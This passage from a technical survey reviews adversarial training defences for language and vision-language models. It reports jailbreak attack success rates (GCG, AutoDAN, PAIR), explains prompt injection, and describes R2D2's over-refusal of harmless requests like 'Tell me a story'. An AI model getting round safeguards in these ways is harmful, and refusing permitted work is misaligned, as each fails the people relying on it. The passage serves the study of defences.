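Xhonneux and colleagues tested the models with GCG and with two attacks that generate more varied prompts, AutoDAN and PAIR. The last three columns give the share of 40 harmful requests on which each attack succeeded. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects:

| Model | MMLU | Harmless requests answered | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
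| Zephyr-7B | 60.3% | 100% | 75% | 60% | 87.5% |
| Zephyr-7B with CAT | 56.7% | 99% | 5% | 0% | 10% |
| R2D2 | 61.7% | 42.5% | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Mistral-7B | 54.3% | 100% | 87.5% | 65% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B with CAT | 50.7% | 100% | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 69.4% | 97.5% | 25% | 12.5% | 40% |
| Phi-3-Mini with CAT | 67.3% | 65% | 5% | 2.5% | 40% |
| Phi-3-Mini with CAPO | 67.2% | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

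Robustness to embedding perturbations carried over well to GCG and AutoDAN, attacks that CAT and CAPO did not use in training. It carried over much less reliably to PAIR, in which another language model rewrites the request. CAT barely helped Mistral against PAIR and did not help Phi-3. A rewritten request may lie too far from the original for small embedding changes to approximate it. The sample is so small that one request changes a result by 2.5 percentage points, and the paper gives R2D2's PAIR figure as 60% in its table but 40% in its text.

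Two further tests suggest that the perturbations themselves matter. Fine-tuning with CAPO's loss but no attack changed GCG's success rate by only 2.5 points on each of two models. Removing the limit on perturbation size reduced the embedding attack's loss to zero for every model, so training had not simply masked the gradient.

Training with a single attack step gave about the same protection against GCG as training with ten. But on image classifiers, single-step training can leave no robustness under PGD. This test used only GCG, so it would not have revealed a weakness that appears under a multi-step embedding attack.

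Xhonneux and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attack and its loss under GCG. They suggested that the embedding attack could stand in for GCG, which takes more compute. The reported p-value of 0.0075 is what four data points would give at that correlation, so the evidence for this is weak.

### Needless refusals

The R2D2 model answered fewer than half of 40 harmless requests and refused even "Tell me a story". Most of the harmful requests in its training data were phrased as commands, and the model had apparently learned to refuse commands in general. Xhonneux and colleagues wrote the harmless requests as commands to expose this.

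Standard benchmarks can miss needless refusals because they usually leave out the chat template, the formatting that marks a user's message in a conversation. R2D2's model scored higher on MMLU than the Zephyr model it was compared with, but with the chat template on, it refused 308 of 5,700 MMLU questions. Zephyr with CAT refused 217, and the original Zephyr refused none.

Conversation quality also fell with CAT, as Zephyr's score on MT-Bench, which rates answers out of ten, dropped from 7.28 to 5.51, slightly below R2D2's 5.74. This is a greater loss than the MMLU results indicate.

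### Perturbing hidden activations

Latent adversarial training moves the attack deeper into the network. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, expected this to work better because later layers represent more abstract features. If f is the part of the network before the attacked layer and g the part after it, the targeted attack and the training step are

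$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} L\bigl(g(f(x)+\delta),\, \tilde y\bigr) , \qquad \min_\theta \; L\bigl(g(f(x)+\delta^*),\, y\bigr) .$$

The attack perturbs four evenly spaced layers at once, each with its own limit, and only at the prompt positions. Training against an untargeted version, which only makes the refusal less likely, worked about as well as the targeted version against some text attacks but much worse against others.

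To preserve usefulness, they either mixed ordinary conversations into training or penalised the KL divergence between the original and trained models' predictions on those conversations. The penalty generally worked better. Its target is fixed, as in robust self-training, but it applies to unperturbed inputs and limits how far the model drifts from the original, rather than how sensitive it is to perturbations.

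The results for Llama-3 8B cover six kinds of harmful prompt, five of them attacks and one a plain request:

| Training | MMLU | Harmless requests answered | PAIR | GCG | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.8% | 100% | 8.9% | 19.7% | 19.6% |
| Refusal training | 63.9% | 100% | 14.3% | 3.9% | 6.0% |
| With embedding and latent attacks | 61.3% | 99.8% | 3.3% | 0.9% | 1.8% |

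Refusal training without any attack accounts for most of the fall in the average attack success rate, in contrast to what Xhonneux and colleagues found with CAPO's loss. But it made the model more vulnerable to PAIR, and only the adversarial version improved on the original against every attack. The model in the last row was trained with two added kinds of perturbation at once, so its results don't show how much the latent ones contributed. The success rates may also be too high. Sheshadri and colleagues estimated that in some cases most of the answers their automatic grader counted as harmful were not.

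On Llama-2, the combined method matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure with over 700 times fewer passes through the network. Both research groups still found ways to get harmful answers from their trained models.

### Work from 2026

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) offers a reason why embedding perturbations protect against text attacks. Fu and Wang studied linear transformers, simplified versions of the networks in language models, that learn a regression task from examples in the prompt. Their bound on the error under attack falls as the training radius in embedding space grows. The bound also depends on the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches different directions, so they add a penalty on these values to continuous adversarial training (CAT).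 The proof doesn't cover the nonlinear networks used in practice.

Other researchers have changed which examples the model trains on. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, give more weight to the harder adversarial examples. Their method guards against the worst reweighting of the training data within a limit, whereas Sinha and colleagues' distributional attacker moves the inputs. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) describes MixAT, a 2025 method that combines text attacks with continuous ones.

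*SecPO* (2026) reports that embedding perturbations did not improve on training with fixed text as a defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page. Training Llama-3.1 8B on a fixed set of text injections lowered the attack success rate to 1.8%, while six versions with embedding perturbations ended between 2.2% and 7.0%. Xhonneux and colleagues had compared CAT with untrained models and with R2D2, but continuous perturbations may add nothing to a strong baseline that already trains on relevant text.

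### Scale and transfer

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, asked whether larger models resist attack better. They mostly studied classifiers, such as spam filters, because a classifier's mistakes are unambiguous. They tested two model families, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion). They counted an attack as successful only on examples that the model had classified correctly before the attack.

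Increasing model size alone did not reliably improve robustness. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million.

Adversarial training helped at every model size. Each round attacks the current model, adds 200 new adversarial examples to a pool, and trains it on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and the clean data, much as Szegedy and colleagues did with images. Five rounds cut the attack success rate on several tasks from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation to reach the same robustness.

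How well the training carried over depended on what changed:

- Training against GCG also protected models of all sizes against BEAST, a weaker attack, roughly in proportion to their robustness to GCG.
- Training on random suffixes gave small models some protection against GCG but did less for large ones.
- When the adversarial text moved from the end of the prompt to a point 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving.
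- When it moved to the start, no model was reliably robust.

The third result is the best evidence that scale helps robustness carry over, but the fourth shows how quickly that benefit disappears. The test at the start of the prompt used only one random seed because it was expensive, but the failure occurred at every size.

Howe and colleagues also compared the computation needed for attack and defence. At a fixed attack success rate of 2%, doubling the computation used for adversarial training less than doubled the computation the attacker needed. The attacker therefore had the advantage at every model size they studied. Larger models shifted the balance towards the defender, and if that trend continued, attack might eventually require more computation than defence. This is an extrapolation from classifiers and one form of defence. Training on latent perturbations, which takes less computation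 than GCG, might change the balance.

### Fine-tuning an image encoder with and without labels

Vision-language models take in images as well as text, so pixel perturbations within a norm ball apply again. CLIP, a widely used vision-language model, has an image encoder and a text encoder that produce embeddings of the same length. To classify an image, it compares the image's embedding with those of captions such as "This is a photo of a cat" and picks the closest caption. It can do this for classes it wasn't trained to recognise, which is called zero-shot classification.

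TeCoA, which Mao, Geng and colleagues introduced in 2022, fine-tunes the image encoder with text supervision. The similarities between the picture and the captions serve as class scores, and training is ordinary PGD training with the cross-entropy loss on the true label. FARE, which Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses neither labels nor captions. With f_θ for the encoder in training and f₀ for the original one, its objective is

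$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \|f_\theta(x+\delta) - f_0(x)\|_2^2 .$$

FARE's objective has the same structure as VAT's smoothness penalty, but the target differs:

| | VAT | FARE |
|---|---|---|
| Output compared | Class probabilities | Image embedding |
| Target | Current model's prediction | Original encoder's embedding |
| Does the target change during training? | Yes | No |
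| Measure of difference | KL divergence | Squared L2 distance |

VAT needs its labelled loss to rule out a model that gives every picture the same prediction. FARE needs no labelled loss because its target, the original CLIP encoder's embedding, is fixed and differs from picture to picture, so an encoder that ignored its input would have a large loss. The perturbation set also includes the unaltered picture, so the worst-case distance that FARE minimises is at least as large as the encoder's drift on that picture. Keeping this distance small therefore lets a language model that already uses CLIP's embeddings use the new encoder without retraining. However, the fixed target also preserves the original encoder's mistakes.

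### Combining the two

*Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (Nguyen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) combines TeCoA and FARE in a method called CARE. CARE trains one encoder with each objective and adds a term to each loss that keeps the two encoders' outputs on clean images close. At every step, it also moves the weights of a third encoder slightly towards the average of the other two, and this third encoder is the final model.

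They trained on ImageNet at L∞ radii of 2/255 and 4/255, then tested a large CLIP encoder with AutoAttack at the radius used in training. The last two columns average 13 datasets absent from the fine-tuning:

| Training and radius | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked | Other datasets, clean | Other datasets, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9% | 0.0% | 73.1% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 80.2% | 62.3% | 60.0% | 43.6% |
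| FARE, 2/255 | 74.2% | 46.1% | 67.0% | 43.1% |
| CARE, 2/255 | 80.7% | 64.2% | 63.6% | 48.1% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 75.2% | 44.3% | 54.2% | 31.9% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 70.4% | 33.3% | 61.1% | 32.4% |
| CARE, 4/255 | 78.1% | 47.1% | 62.2% | 34.5% |

Nguyen and colleagues describe TeCoA as stronger on classes seen in training and FARE as better at transferring robustness to new data. The first claim clearly holds. On new data, FARE's advantage is almost entirely in clean accuracy, and their accuracies under attack are within about half a point of each other.

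One of the 13 datasets also distorts the averages. It has two classes of medical images, and FARE at 4/255 scores 50.0% on it without attack and 50.2% under attack, about what an encoder would score by always choosing the same class. Without this dataset, average accuracy under attack is 30.9% for TeCoA, 31.0% for FARE and 34.5% for CARE, so CARE's lead is larger than in the table.

CARE's advantage is less consistent elsewhere. With a smaller encoder at 4/255, its accuracy under attack was higher than TeCoA's on the other datasets (25.6% versus 23.0%) but lower on ImageNet (25.4% versus 28.6%). Nguyen and colleagues also put the large encoders into LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures. Under attack at 4/255, average accuracy on two sets of questions was 23.0% with CARE, 20.7% with FARE and 20.5% with TeCoA, while CARE and FARE tied on writing captions. CARE took 83 hours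 to train, compared with about 50 for either TeCoA or FARE. All three trained for the same number of steps, so the comparison doesn't show whether TeCoA or FARE would have matched CARE with equal computing time.

These tests alter only the picture. They don't measure whether the model resists a harmful text prompt.

### What a certificate can cover in text

Certificates for text need a finite list of permitted edits. Suppose a classifier reads a 20-word review, and each word may stay as it is or become one of seven synonyms. That gives 8²⁰, or about 10¹⁸, versions. Interval bound propagation can cover them all in one calculation by giving each word a box that contains the embeddings of its eight options. If the correct class scores highest at every point in the boxes, the classifier labels every permitted version correctly.

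Voting over random deletions, a relative of randomised smoothing, can guarantee a prediction against edits anywhere in the text. A model classifies many copies of the text, each with random tokens deleted, and the class with the most votes wins. Suppose each token is deleted with a probability of 0.9 and an attacker changes three tokens. All three are deleted from 0.9³, or 73%, of the copies, which are then the same as if there had been no attack. The attacker can change at most the other 27% of the votes. A class that had 90% of the vote keeps at least 63%, so it still wins whichever three tokens the attacker changes.

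The same calculation shows how quickly the guarantee is lost as the attacker adds tokens. If the attacker appends 20 tokens, only 12% of the copies lose all of them, and the attacker may change the classifier's output on the other 88%. Deleting more tokens would help, but it leaves the classifier with less of the original text.

Wang and colleagues judge that certified methods for text usually rely on constraints that are impractical in real applications, and that some take too long to verify. They also point out that defences built on synonym lists have limited use because the defender usually doesn't know which edits an attacker will make.

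Open-ended misuse of a chat model falls mostly outside such sets of edits. A person who wants harmful help can write any prompt of any length, rather than changing a few words in a fixed text. There is also no single correct output to certify. Howe and colleagues needed another language model to judge whether a chat model had answered a harmful question. Even a valid certificate guarantees only that the output stays the same under the listed edits, so a model that complies with a harmful request could be certified to keep complying.
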